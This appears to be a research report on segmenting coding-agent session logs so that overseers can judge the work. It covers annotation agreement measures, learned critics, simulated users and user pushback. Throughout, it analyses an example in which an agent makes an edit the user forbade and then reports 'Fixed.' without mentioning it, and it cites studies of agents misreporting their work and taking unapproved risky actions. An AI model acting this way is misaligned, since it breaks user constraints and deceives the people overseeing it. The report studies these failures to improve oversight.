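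Hirst replied that a program can store rules as options and choose among them. Chapman thought this missed the point, but argued that computers can follow rules that aren't written into them. Chapman's example was an Ethernet network, where only one computer may transmit at a time. No computer contains this rule, and they regularly break it by accident, then repair the damage by retransmitting. Tisserand, Armetta and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential annotations for naturally-occurring HRI*, accept Button's case against hand-written rules, but propose that a learning algorithm could find the patterns in labeled recordings. Language models also learn from data, so the objection to hand-written rules mostly no longer applies in practice. The problem of later turns remains, because annotators still work from written instructions.

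Stivers (2015), in *Coding social interaction*, defends formal coding as long as the codes come from close analysis of individual cases. Stivers concedes that codes flatten complex behavior. But conversation analysts already depend on clear descriptions of types of turn and make claims about what is common or rare. Coding also lets them answer new questions, such as whether a practice varies with age or culture.

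In *CA and its heresies*, Macbeth replies that these aren't conversation analysis's own questions, and that categorizing an event doesn't explain how the participants produced it. His main example is a study in which Hömke, Holler and Levinson found that listeners' long blinks (at least 410 milliseconds) were especially common after speakers corrected themselves. Macbeth objects that nothing shows the participants noticed the difference between long and short blinks. With good enough video, anyone can apply such a threshold and get nearly the same result, so the labels are highly reliable, but a long blink may not be a unit for the participants. The same is true of the boundaries that an agent's software writes into its log.

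Stivers's position answers much of Schegloff's objection. If case analysis has shown where an event could relevantly occur, coders can count at those places only. In *Finding codability*, Stivers and Rossi (2025) discuss how to do this by restricting a phenomenon by its form and its position in a sequence. Stivers and colleagues' ten-language study of response times did roughly this by measuring only after yes–no questions. But it kept only questions that received a response, so it couldn't count missing answers.

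It does less to answer Button. Good case analysis produces better codes, but coders still meet turns that could be two things at once. Ten years later, Deppermann and Gubina (2025), in *Coding actions in social interaction*, still list recurrent problems of coding, including ambiguous actions, actions that nobody responds to and how to divide the data. Macbeth's objection is less serious for overseers, who have their own questions and don't need to contribute to conversation analysis. They can ask, as Schegloff himself proposed in 1993, whether the benefit of coding is worth the detail it loses.

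### How annotation schemes define a unit

Rollet and Clavel point out in *Talk to You Later* that a learning algorithm needs a limited number of stable categories. Conversation analysts instead study what a turn does at its particular place in a conversation, and annotation schemes are compromises between the two.

The best-known early scheme was for Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations between strangers. One group of annotators divided the transcripts into *utterance units*, each a sentence or something shorter that the annotator heard as complete, such as "uh-huh". A second group then labeled what each unit did, such as make a statement, ask a yes-no question or agree. The researchers reduced these labels to 42 classes. An utterance unit resembles a turn-constructional unit, except that the annotator decides whether it is complete and doesn't need evidence that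 the listener heard it that way.

The international standard for labeling dialogue, ISO 24617-2, uses a more flexible unit called the *functional segment*, a minimal stretch of communicative behavior that has at least one function. The standard sorts functions into nine dimensions, including the task itself, feedback, and the management of turns and time. A segment can have one function in each dimension.

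Suppose Ana asks when she can have the long ladder, and Ben answers, "You can have the long ladder on, let me think, Saturday." The answer is a single segment with a gap where Ben says "let me think." That phrase is a separate segment with two functions, since it gives Ben time to think and lets him keep the turn. "The long ladder" is part of the answer, but it also shows that Ben heard which ladder Ana meant, so an annotator can mark it as an overlapping segment with a feedback function.

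This handles some cases that a single sequence of cuts can't. L16 in the example session belongs partly to the old request and partly to a new one, so it counts as two functional segments. But annotators have more decisions to make, and so more ways to disagree.

### Measuring agreement on boundaries

Two annotators can agree on the boundaries of units but disagree on the labels, or the reverse, so researchers need to measure agreement on each separately. The simplest measure for boundaries is the share of possible boundary positions where both annotators made the same decision, but it is badly misleading when boundaries are rare.

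The 16-line example session has 15 places where an annotator could make a cut. Suppose annotator A cuts after L3, L10 and L15, and annotator B only after L10 and L15. They make the same decision at 14 of the 15 places, so their raw agreement is 0.93. However, an annotator who made no cuts would still agree with A at 12 places, for a raw agreement of 0.80.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected if each annotator scattered the same number of cuts at random:

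$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Annotator A cuts at 3 of the 15 places and annotator B at 2, and they agree at 14 of the 15 (0.933). By chance, both would cut at a given place with probability 0.20 × 0.133 = 0.027, and neither would cut there with probability 0.80 × 0.867 = 0.693. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.72, and kappa is (0.933 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.76. For the annotator who made no cuts, kappa is 0.

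The difference between raw agreement and kappa matters even more for long records. If the log had 200 lines but the annotators still made the same number of cuts and disagreed on only one, raw agreement would rise to 0.995, while kappa would be about 0.80.

Kappa gives a cut one line away from A's no more credit than a cut far away. Three other measures were designed to give credit for near misses.

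*WindowDiff* slides a window along the record and calculates the share of positions where the two annotators have different numbers of cuts inside it. It is an error rate, so 0 is perfect. The window is half as long as the average segment of the annotator chosen as the reference. *Boundary similarity* pairs up the two annotators' cuts and gives full credit for an exact match, partial credit for a near miss and none for an unmatched cut. It ignores places where neither annotator cut. The table compares four annotators with A, with half credit for a cut one line off.

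| Cuts after | Raw agreement | Kappa | WindowDiff (error) | Boundary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10, L15 (annotator B) | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| L3, L9, L15 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| L3, L6, L15 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.80 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

Kappa gives the same score to the second annotator, who put one cut a line early, and the third, who put it four lines early. The other two measures score them differently, but only one of them penalizes missing a cut, as B did, as much as misplacing one by a line. WindowDiff also depends on which annotator is the reference. If B is the reference, the window is longer and the error between A and B rises from 0.14 to 0.23.

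Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing is based on stretches of the record instead of the cuts between units. It compares the length over which two annotators' units differ with the length expected by chance. It also works when most of the record belongs to no unit, as when annotators mark only repairs. Gamma, a more recent measure by Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), also allows units to overlap or to nest, as insert sequences do.

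Whether a near miss matters depends on what the overseer wants to know, so no formula can decide it. A cut after L9 instead of L10 moves the agent's "Fixed." into the next unit. This is harmless if the overseer is counting requests, but it matters if the overseer is checking whether the agent's report was true, because the report is now separated from the work.

The measures also don't explain why annotators disagree. Annotator A treated the clarifying exchange in L1–L3 as its own unit, while B treated it as part of the request. If the instructions had said that a clarifying question belongs to the request it clarifies, they might have agreed completely. Conversation analysis helps by supplying such definitions, with reasons for them.

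### What agreement researchers have found

The Switchboard annotators agreed on 84% of labels, with a kappa of 0.80. By a common convention, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". The Switchboard figures don't measure agreement on boundaries, because the annotators worked on transcripts that others had already divided into units.

*The Reliability of a Dialogue Structure Coding Scheme* (Carletta et al., 1997) measured annotators' agreement on boundaries and labels separately, using recordings of the Map Task, in which one person guides another along a route on a map. For *moves*, which are single actions such as an instruction or a question, four annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 on boundaries and 0.83 on the type of move.

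Annotators agreed less on larger units. A *game* in this scheme runs from an opening move until its purpose is fulfilled or abandoned, so it is close to a request segment. Pairs of annotators agreed on 70% of the places where games began. Where all four agreed on the beginning, pairs agreed on the end only 65% of the time. Kappa was 0.59 for the boundaries of *transactions*, which cover a whole subtask. The percentages aren't directly comparable with the kappas, but annotators clearly found it easier to agree on small units than on the larger ones an overseer might prefer.

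*Negotiating shared understanding* (Healey, Hough and colleagues, 2025) collects results from nine coding schemes for repair. One scheme, which covers nearly all types of repair, reached an average kappa of 0.76. Two schemes for clarification questions averaged around 0.75 to 0.78, and annotators using a German scheme reached 0.70 when identifying the source of the problem.

The closest thing to a boundary test in their collection is a scheme for self-repair in which three annotators marked individual words. Agreement was 95% for the words being replaced and 97% for the words replacing them. The published kappas of 0.90 and 0.94 come from a variant that assumes annotators would agree half the time by chance. If the 95% includes the many words outside any repair, chance agreement would be higher than that, and the kappa of 0.90 is too high. For example, if each annotator marked one word in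 ten, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.72.

Agreement between annotators also doesn't show that they are right. Healey and colleagues tested their own scheme on 76 published examples of repair with the labels removed, and it gave the same category as the expert analysis in 75% of cases. They consider this good enough for coarse comparisons but not for classifying every instance. The published examples may be unusually clear.

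One of their German examples shows why a turn can be hard to label. Two people are planning an apartment, and one says that it should preferably be square. The other says, "The mirror." The first replies, "No, the room." If the second speaker says "The mirror" to check what the first meant, he is initiating repair. If he says it to confirm what he thought he had heard, he reveals a misunderstanding, and "No, the room" is a third-position repair. The scheme allows both readings. Its questions cover both earlier and later turns, so a later turn can reverse an earlier label. This partly answers Button's objection, but an annotator can't reliably finish labeling a turn until the next one arrives.

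Healey and colleagues also warn that how a transcript is divided affects how it is labeled. If someone divides it first without repair in mind, annotators will miss some repairs.

### Language models as annotators of repair

Human annotation is slow. Tisserand and colleagues report that an experienced analyst needs seven minutes to label one minute of conversation between people and a library robot, even with approximate labels. Detailed transcription takes about an hour per minute of conversation. At that rate, nobody could label the output of a widely used agent by hand, so overseers have good reason to try language models instead.

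Healey and colleagues cite an earlier automatic system that found self-repairs with an F1 score of 85%, which fell to 62% on conversations unlike its training data. F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that are real. For clarification requests, which are rarer and more varied, the best score among earlier systems was 55%.

Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, tested whether language models do better. They looked at repairs that the listener initiates, and gave the models structured instructions to reason step by step before labeling. They used two collections of recordings, which *Do Visual Features Improve Other-Initiated Repair Detection?* (2026) describes in more detail:

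| | NOXI | CABB-S |
|---|---|---|
| Language | French | Dutch |
| Setting | An expert and a novice discuss a topic by video | Two people match objects face to face |
| Length | 7 hours | 8 hours |
| Repairs initiated by the listener | 47 | 378 |
| Open requests ("Huh?") | 47.8% | 6.3% |
| Restricted requests ("Who?") | 37% | 10.3% |
| Restricted offers ("The red one?") | 15.2% | 83.4% |

Ngo and colleagues produced the NOXI labels themselves and call the reliability of the human annotation considerable. The models' labels matched the human labels only weakly in both collections. The models were especially poor at recognizing when a listener had signaled trouble, which an annotator of these repairs has to find first.

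Ngo and colleagues examined the models' explanations for disputed labels and found that the models relied on word patterns and neglected the conversational context. This would explain both false positives and misses. "Really?" looks like a request for repair but often only expresses surprise, while a listener can signal trouble by repeating a word or looking puzzled. The explanations also sounded reasonable but were misleading, so a reviewer can't check a label just by reading the model's explanation.

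Another recent test seems more encouraging, but it included few positive cases. In *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026), two language models judged whether AI agents on the internet forum Moltbook made a substantive repair, such as a clarification or a partial concession, after being challenged. A person also labeled 55 of the cases and found only four repairs. GPT-5.4 missed one of them and agreed with the person on 98.2% of cases (kappa 0.85). Claude missed two and agreed on 96.4% (kappa 0.65). One more miss would have lowered GPT-5.4's kappa to Claude's level. The task was also easier in one respect, since the challenge was already identified and the models only had to judge the response.

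Repair in NOXI is so rare that raw agreement would be almost meaningless. If speakers changed every ten seconds, seven hours would contain about 2,500 turns, and a model that never reported a repair would agree with the human annotators on 98% of them. An overseer should therefore measure what share of the human-labeled repairs the model found. To avoid labeling thousands of turns without repairs, people can label a sample that includes many likely repairs, plus some random turns to catch repairs that have no obvious wording.

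Piskala and colleagues have three models vote on goal boundaries. Such voting is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because models that all depend on the same words will agree on the same mistake, and the case will never reach a human expert.

These results come from spoken conversation, and a typed session with an agent may be easier to label. The model receives everything the user typed, and users often object in plain words, as at L11. Stronger models have appeared since Ngo and colleagues did their work. But a typed question such as "Wasn't the schema supposed to stay as it was?" could be a request for information or a complaint that the agent broke a condition, and a model can label it reliably only if it connects the question to L1 and L8.

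## Is a request with its completed answer a usable unit for tool-using agents?

A request segment runs from the user's request to the agent's report of completion. The first one in the example session, L1–L10, includes both the schema edit at L8 and the condition in L1 that makes the edit a violation. It has the same structure as Ana's request for the ladder. L1 and L10 form the main pair, and L2 and L3 are an insert sequence. The user would have reason to complain if the agent stopped after L3.

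L4 to L9 have no counterpart in the ladder conversation. They contain the work itself, which the agent does through tool calls and then reports at L10.

A tool call and its result look like a small adjacency pair. The call makes a result due, and if none arrives, the agent can notice and try again. An error message resembles a request for repair, since it identifies a problem with the call and leaves the agent to fix it. But most tools can't hold the agent to account. If the agent ignored the failed test at L7, the test program wouldn't request an explanation, and the edit at L8 goes through whether or not the user allowed it. A tool also can't correct a misunderstanding in third position. If the agent runs the wrong test by mistake, it gets an accurate result for that test, which may look just like the result it wanted. In the example, only the user can object, and the user hears nothing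 between L3 and L10.

### Requests that people answer with actions

People often answer a request by doing something. In *Recruitment*, Kendrick and Drew (2016) studied how people get help from one another, using about 300 cases from video recordings of friends, family and colleagues. In one case, Graham has rolled a cigarette but has nothing to light it with, so he asks Daniel to pass him matches. Daniel says "yeah" and tosses them over. The "yeah" adds little, because Graham can see the matches arrive.

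Kendrick and Drew describe five ways of getting help, and a direct request is only one of them. People also report a difficulty, let out a cry such as "oh god", or visibly struggle, and sometimes a helper anticipates the problem before it happens. A request obliges the other person to help, while the other four only create an opportunity to. A request also specifies the solution, whereas after a report the helper has to think of one. For example, when Kerry complains about having to eat dinner in front of the researchers' camera, James suggests turning it off.

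This difference affects how to divide an agent's log. Suppose the user had written only that the date test fails. That is a report, and it doesn't require any particular answer. A script that opens a segment at every user message would still treat it as a request, so an agent that explained the problem without fixing it would seem to have failed. The difference also affects who is responsible for the solution. If the user asks for a schema edit, the user has chosen it, but if the user only mentions the failing test and the agent edits the schema, the agent has.

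A person can offer help without being asked only if they see that it is needed. Kendrick and Drew describe Liz, who rubs her lip just as her friend turns away and then has to ask for moisturizer. Similarly, the failed test at L7 is in the log, but a user who isn't reading the log can't offer help, so the agent has to stop and ask.

Kendrick and Drew limit their study to help that people give here and now. In *Establishing agreement* (1987), Houtkoop-Steenstra studied requests, invitations and offers in Dutch telephone calls. The book separates "immediate" proposals, which someone can carry out at once, from "remote" ones, which have to wait. *Making arrangements* (Houtkoop-Steenstra, 1987) describes a five-part sequence for settling remote proposals, whereas a request and its answer have only two parts.

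Someone who accepts a remote proposal, one to be carried out later, has to commit to it in words because there is no action to see yet. Using Danish data, Steensig and Heinemann explain in *The social and moral work of modal constructions in granting remote requests* that people can grant an immediate request simply by doing it, while a remote one calls for a full clause that commits them to doing it later. Lindström (2017), in *Accepting remote proposals*, found much the same in 34 sequences from Swedish telephone calls, where "yes" alone was not enough. Houtkoop-Steenstra's evidence on immediate proposals is more limited, since the proposals all come from callers asking for somebody else to come to the phone, as *3 Het voorstel*, a Dutch review of the book, points out.

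Work given to an agent falls between the two kinds. The agent starts at once, so a promise seems unnecessary, but the user usually doesn't watch the work and learns of the result from a report. Anyone present can see whether Daniel's matches arrive, but a report like "Fixed." can be false or, as here, leave out something important. An overseer therefore can't judge a request segment from its first and last messages alone and has to read the work between them.

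The comparison also suggests asking the agent for a commitment before a long task. If the agent had written after L3 that it would repair the parser and leave the schema unchanged, the user would have known that it had registered the condition. An overseer could also have compared L8 with that statement. The Danish and Swedish findings suggest that a bare "OK" would not be enough. This extrapolates from conversations between people, and the agent might not keep its commitment.

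### Request segments in real coding work

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, and divided them into 151,837 units of this kind, about four per conversation. Each unit, or segment, begins with a user's message and ends when the agent calls a tool named "finish". They did this to train a *critic*, a model that reads a segment and predicts whether the work succeeded.

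To train it, they needed segments with known outcomes, which were scarce. Their evidence came from pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project's code. For 9,750 segments (6%), they knew whether the project had merged the pull request. For 5,349 (4%), they could also calculate *code survival*, the share of the segment's code that remained in the final merged version:

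$$\text{survival}(s_i) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{lines in final}(c)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \text{lines total}(c)}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of commits (saved batches of changes) that segment $s_i$ produced, and the sums count added and modified lines.

Suppose both request segments in the example end with a commit. The first adds six lines to the parser and four to the schema. The second removes the four schema lines and rewrites two of the parser lines, and the project then merges the result. Four of the first segment's ten lines survive, so it scores 0.4, while the second scores 1. These scores seem fair, but they depend on the user's objection at L11. If the user had not noticed the schema edit, all ten lines would have survived and the first segment would have scored 1.

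Wang and colleagues give reasons why it is unclear which segment deserves credit for an outcome. Several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and users may undo the agent's changes or add their own before the merge. A user's next message can revise the earlier request, and later segments can overwrite earlier work. Real conversations also have no natural end. When one grows too long for the model, the software condenses the earlier part and the work continues.

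Condensation also affects where segments begin and end. Wang and colleagues took it as a sign of a new episode when the retained text in the stored records no longer matched what came before, for example because of condensation, or when the agent's set of tools had changed. But software can condense a conversation in the middle of a task, when neither the user nor the agent has finished anything. Wang and colleagues' formal definition also has only one user message per segment, so it leaves open where an exchange like L2–L3 belongs.

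Because so few segments had outcomes, Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 model label every segment for 24 features of behavior. The model read the segment and the user's next message, if there was one. Thirteen of the features describe problems with the agent's work, such as ignoring an instruction, skipping tests or taking a risky action without permission. Nine describe the user's next message, such as whether the user corrects the agent or asks it to undo something. The other two cover technical failures. Using the next message in this way is close to the next-turn proof procedure, since L11 shows how the user took the report at L10.

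The features predicted success much better on benchmarks than in real use. On two benchmarks, where automatic tests decide the outcome, segments with an incomplete implementation succeeded 21 percentage points less often than others. In the real conversations, the difference was one point in the other direction and not statistically significant. Outcomes there were 13 points worse in segments with requests to undo work, but 5 points better in segments where the agent took risky actions without permission. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effects to noisy outcomes and the difficulty of assigning credit. For an overseer, the result for risky actions means that code can survive even when the agent took a risk nobody approved.

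The table shows how well different critics predicted real outcomes. AUC is the probability that a critic gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the critic learned from | AUC for merged pull requests | AUC for code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes as well | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and the 24 features | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.69 |

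The critics trained only on benchmarks were useless for real work. A benchmark run typically has a single segment, no user follow-up and a different definition of success, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the failure. The features didn't reliably help. They lowered the AUC for merged pull requests, and they helped with code survival only when success required every line of a segment to survive.

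Even the best critic, at 0.69, is a weak judge of single segments, perhaps partly because they are long. Real segments average 38,000 tokens (pieces of words), and a tenth have 69,000 or more. The critic reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the beginning of anything longer. The user's request is normally at the beginning, so in some of the longest segments the critic may judge the answer without the request.

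### Letting the agent declare the end of a request

An agent can remove some of the doubt about boundaries by declaring why it is stopping. The benchmark in *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) requires this by giving the agent two ways to end a turn, a tool called "finish" for a final answer and one called "message_user" for a question. At L2 the agent would use "message_user", which leaves the request open, and at L10 it would use "finish". The clarifying exchange then clearly belongs to the request it clarifies.

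The benchmark has 2,620 problems. Each starts with a deliberately vague request, such as asking when the big game is, and continues with two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. A language model plays the user, and stored or simulated responses replace live tools. Another model judges whether the agent fully met each request. Its verdicts agreed substantially with human judgments (kappa = 0.68).

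The best of nine agents, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of the requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of the dialogues. If its successes were independent, it would have completed all three in about 34% of dialogues (0.696³), so they cluster somewhat, perhaps because some problems are easier across all three requests. Both rates describe the same behavior, but the lower one is more relevant to a user whose requests depend on one another.

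All nine agents did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Opus 4.8 scored 74.7%, then 65.4%, then 68.6%. Some of this decline may come from how Gholami and colleagues divided the dialogues, because the judge sees only the part that belongs to the current request. In one case, a tool reported the contents of a user's cryptocurrency wallet during the first request. On a follow-up, a second tool returned an empty list, and the agent repeated the earlier figures. The judge called them fabricated. Gholami and colleagues point out that the judge was wrong, although the answer may still have been a failure, because the agent didn't resolve the conflict between the two tools.

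It is unclear how much this problem contributed to the decline. In its explanations, the judge alleged unsupported content in 16.5% of failed follow-ups and 7.3% of failed first requests. Missing evidence could have misled the judge more often on follow-ups, but agents may also invent more as a conversation goes on.

The example session could produce the same mistake. If the documentation that the user requests at L16 states that dates are in UTC, a judge who reads only from L16 onward can't tell where that claim came from. An overseer can avoid this by showing the judge the earlier conversation and asking for a verdict on the current request only. The judge then has more to read, so each verdict costs more.

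Declared endings also depend on the agent using the right signal. In 56.1% of its dialogues, the model GPT-OSS gave at least one answer as ordinary text without calling "finish". The software treated such an answer as a message, so the request stayed open while the simulated user kept talking. In one dialogue, the judge therefore compared a question about when a game starts with an answer about food. If the agent in the example had written "Fixed." without calling "finish", L1–L15 would form one segment. That segment ends with a correct fix, so a judge could pass it and overlook the forbidden edit in the middle.

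### Requests that depend on one another

The follow-ups in *ToolTurns* build on earlier answers by design. In *Conversational DNA*, Lin (2025) counted the reply links that annotators had marked in Molweni, a collection of group conversations between people, and found that 35.1% of 78,245 links joined messages that weren't next to each other. Lin cautions that a marked link is weaker than the relation conversation analysts mean, because it doesn't show that the earlier message made the later one due. A conversation between one user and one agent should have fewer links between separated messages than a group conversation, but it can have them, as when L10 answers L1.

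*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mapped which turns depended on which in 378 coding conversations between users and chatbots, counting each user message and its response as one turn. In 65.87% of the conversations, each turn built on the one before. In 15.61%, several independent questions branched off from one central topic. The remaining 18.52% formed trees, in which branches had branches of their own. Trees were the most common pattern in conversations of more than four turns, at 61.43%.

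Dividing the work into successive requests fits a chain fairly well but loses information about a tree. Suppose the user in the example asks for documentation, then returns to the parser, and later asks for a change to the documentation. The third request depends on the first, and an overseer who compares it only with the second will misunderstand it.

Zhang and colleagues call trees a high-risk pattern because the chatbot failed to follow at least one instruction in 94.28% of them, compared with 73.49% of chains. Length alone could explain most of this difference, since trees are mostly long and longer conversations give the chatbot more chances to fail. Across all the conversations, the chatbots failed to follow 51.76% of instructions. If they failed at that rate independently on every turn, 77% of two-turn conversations and 97% of five-turn conversations would contain a failure.

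The study also recorded 46 cases in which a model lost an instruction from an earlier turn. An overseer who judges each request separately would miss these. In the example, the condition in L1 presumably still applies after L16. If the agent added comments to the schema while writing the documentation, the new segment would not show that this was forbidden.

Observers can often recognize separate topics. Before analyzing conversations that mixed topics, Zhang and colleagues had a language model split them by topic. Two people checked 383 of the results, agreed closely (kappa 0.87) and judged 92% to be correct. But checking a proposed division is easier than making one. The Map Task annotators, who had to find the ends of games themselves, agreed much less often.

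### Following outcomes across turns

Another option is to define the unit by what the user wants, however many turns it takes. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) did this in *SWE-WhatIf* to replay recorded coding sessions with new agents. They needed a simulated user who would object only when there was something to object to, because the recorded user's messages might not fit what a new agent had done. The objection at L11, for example, would make no sense to an agent that had never touched the schema.

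Their system uses language models to extract the user's *intents* from a recording. An intent is an outcome or piece of information that the user wanted. It has criteria for when the agent has satisfied it, and it may have conditions for when the user raises or drops it. After each agent turn, the simulated user checks the criteria and conditions, updates each intent's status and writes a reply. An intent can be blocked (its conditions don't hold yet), open (the user could now raise it), raised, dropped, or abandoned because the agent has stopped making progress.

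In the example, one intent would be a passing date test, with the criterion that the schema stays unchanged. It starts at L1, and L8 breaks its criterion. L11 is an objection to that and doesn't start a new intent. The agent satisfies the intent by L14, and the user accepts the work at L16. The documentation would be a second intent, blocked until the fix is done. L16 belongs to both intents without being split.

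Kim and colleagues tested the system on 89 real sessions. They first compared the simulated replies with those of the real users, both on the original recordings and on rewritten versions with the same content. To test whether the simulated user adapts, they then replayed each session with two agents, one instructed to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. With a good simulated user, the second agent should do better.

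| What the simulated user works from | Similarity, original sessions (0–100) | Similarity, rewritten sessions (0–100) | Win rate of the better-behaved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, criteria and conditions | 49.1 | 45.1 | 66.3% |
| A script of the user's later messages | 45.9 | 44.7 | 55.6% |
| The same intents and criteria, played by a terse colleague | 33.2 | 33.1 | 50.6% |
| The same intents and criteria, with no persona | 25.6 | 25.2 | 55.1% |

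Only the full system and a version of it without the user's writing style gave the better-behaved agent a win rate significantly above the 50% expected by chance. The last two simulators in the table had the same intents and criteria, so a list of goals is apparently not enough. The conditions and the running record of what is settled probably explain the difference in results, although the simulators differed in other ways too. The results are only indirect evidence that the intents are correct, and they don't show that two observers would extract the same ones from a recording.

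Kim and colleagues score a replay by the share of goals $s$ that the agent meets, adjusted for how often the user had to write:

$$\text{score} = s \cdot \frac{n_{\text{real}} + 1}{n_{\text{sim}} + 1}$$

Here $n_{\text{real}}$ and $n_{\text{sim}}$ are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request. The user in the example sent three (L3, L11 and L16). A new agent that asks about UTC but leaves the schema alone would need only two messages from the user, so it would score 4/3 if it met every goal. An agent that correctly guesses UTC without asking would need one and score 2. The measure counts an answer to a sensible question as the same burden as a complaint, so it can reward agents for guessing.

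The choice of unit also affected which agent ranked highest. Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 tasks. On the 35 tasks where no intent depended on events during the work, GPT-6 Sol came first and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fourth. On the 23 tasks where the user raised an intent only in response to an event, such as a failing test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first and GPT-6 Sol fourth. The groups are small and each model attempted each task once, so the exact order could easily change. Still, an evaluation that treats every task as one request with one answer would leave out the second kind of work.

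In a study with 16 users of coding agents, 13 agreed that the simulation of them made requests and reacted as they would. When they rated individual replies, they marked 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

The system counts any outcome as accepted unless the user objected. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this misses unexpressed dissatisfaction. It also misses problems that users never noticed. If the user in the example had overlooked the schema edit and stopped after L10, the system would have counted the work as accepted even though the recording contained a violated condition.

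## Do users' corrections show where an agent went wrong?

The next-turn proof procedure also works for agents, because the user's next message shows how the user took the agent's work. The user's objection at L11 that the schema was off limits is better evidence of what the user wanted than an outside judge's guess, and an overseer gets it without extra work. This report uses *pushback* to mean a user's correction, rejection or failure report after an agent turn.

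Pushback is less helpful for locating the error. The complaint at L11 comes three lines after its cause at L8, and in a longer run the gap could be hundreds of lines. L11 also opens a new request segment, so a program that locates the error in the segment containing the complaint would pick L11–L15, where the agent did nothing wrong.

An overseer can trace L11 to L8 because the user mentions the schema. "Undo that" would have referred to all of L4–L9. If the user had reported that another program had stopped working, someone would have had to trace that symptom to the edit.

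Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, collected 16,118 episodes of pushback from 20,574 sessions with coding agents. They had a language model read each session as a whole, because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only next to an instruction in the third. But to fit long sessions in, they cut the middle out of long agent turns, keeping as little as 500 characters per turn. A step like L8 could easily be in the part they cut. This matters less for classifying the problems, which was their purpose, but it would make the method a poor way to find the step responsible.

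The cause often wasn't clear from the log either. The model that labeled the episodes could not determine a cause in 27% of them, and in about half of those where the agent had written faulty code or misreported its work. Two researchers who labeled 100 episodes agreed on the form of the problem in 79% but on its cause in only 65%.

### Repair and complaint

Pushback includes both repair and complaints. Repair, in the strict sense, deals with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. A complaint is about how somebody did something, and it can arise even when that person understood the request.

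In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, but the agent built a list that keeps loading as the user scrolls. If the developer then explains what they meant, the explanation is third-position repair, because the agent's work revealed the misunderstanding.

L11 is in the same position, but it is a complaint, because the user treats L1 as clear and holds the agent to it instead of offering a new version.

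The difference affects where an overseer should look. In the pagination case, the trouble began when the agent misread the request, and each later step may have been sensible given that misreading. Searching for one bad step would be pointless, and the agent should probably have asked a question before it started. In the schema case, the request was clear and a single step violated it.

The two can be hard to tell apart. The agent might have thought that "leave the schema alone" ruled out deleting tables but allowed adding a column. The user could complain in the same words either way, and the log might not show which happened.

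Tang and colleagues' categories show roughly how much pushback concerns understanding. The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have more than one label.

| Problem behind the pushback | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| The agent misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| The agent misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| The agent wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
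| The agent misdiagnosed the state of the project | 11.6% |
| The agent went beyond the task | 10.2% |
| The agent got a command or tool call wrong | 2.9% |

Only the second row clearly fits the strict definition of repair. Some violated constraints may also have been misunderstandings, but the labeling model attributed 74% of them to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received. Most pushback on coding agents therefore seems to be complaint rather than repair.

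Some researchers use "repair" to mean correcting either an error or a misunderstanding. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do so in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, where they look for repair in forum replies written by language models, using a list of 19 verbal cues. Their detector barely agreed with a language model that judged the same replies (kappa of 0.01 to 0.03), so they treat their results on repair as exploratory. Word lists are a poor way to find repair under any definition, so the broad definition may not be the cause. But even a perfect detector that used this definition would give an overseer a single number for errors and misunderstandings, which have different solutions.

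### How often users push back

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions from developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each prompt was pushback, with the earlier conversation as context. The table gives the three categories of pushback, with invented examples.

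| Category | What the user does | A possible message after L10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out a mistake, supplies missing information or changes direction | "I said to leave the schema alone" |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverts the work without saying what was wrong | "Undo that" |
| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | "The test still fails on my machine" |

Baumann and colleagues measured these rates only in sessions with Claude Code. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Tang and colleagues quote a pushback rate of 41% from the first release of the data, in April, which had less than a third as many sessions.

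Users often push back in sessions that turn out fairly well, so these figures don't mean that half of the agents' work failed. A model that rated whole sessions from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50. The "correction" category also includes users who change their own minds, as in "on second thought, skip the tests", where the agent may have done nothing wrong. Such changes are probably a small part of the total. Baumann and colleagues classified the user as a "mind changer" in only about 5% to 8% of sessions, although other users may occasionally change their minds too.

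People can recognize pushback reliably when they can see the conversation. Two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was pushback for 85 of 90 prompts (kappa 0.89) and chose the same category for 80 (kappa 0.83). The annotators also wrote the paper and had already refined the instructions together on ten other prompts, so outside annotators might agree less.

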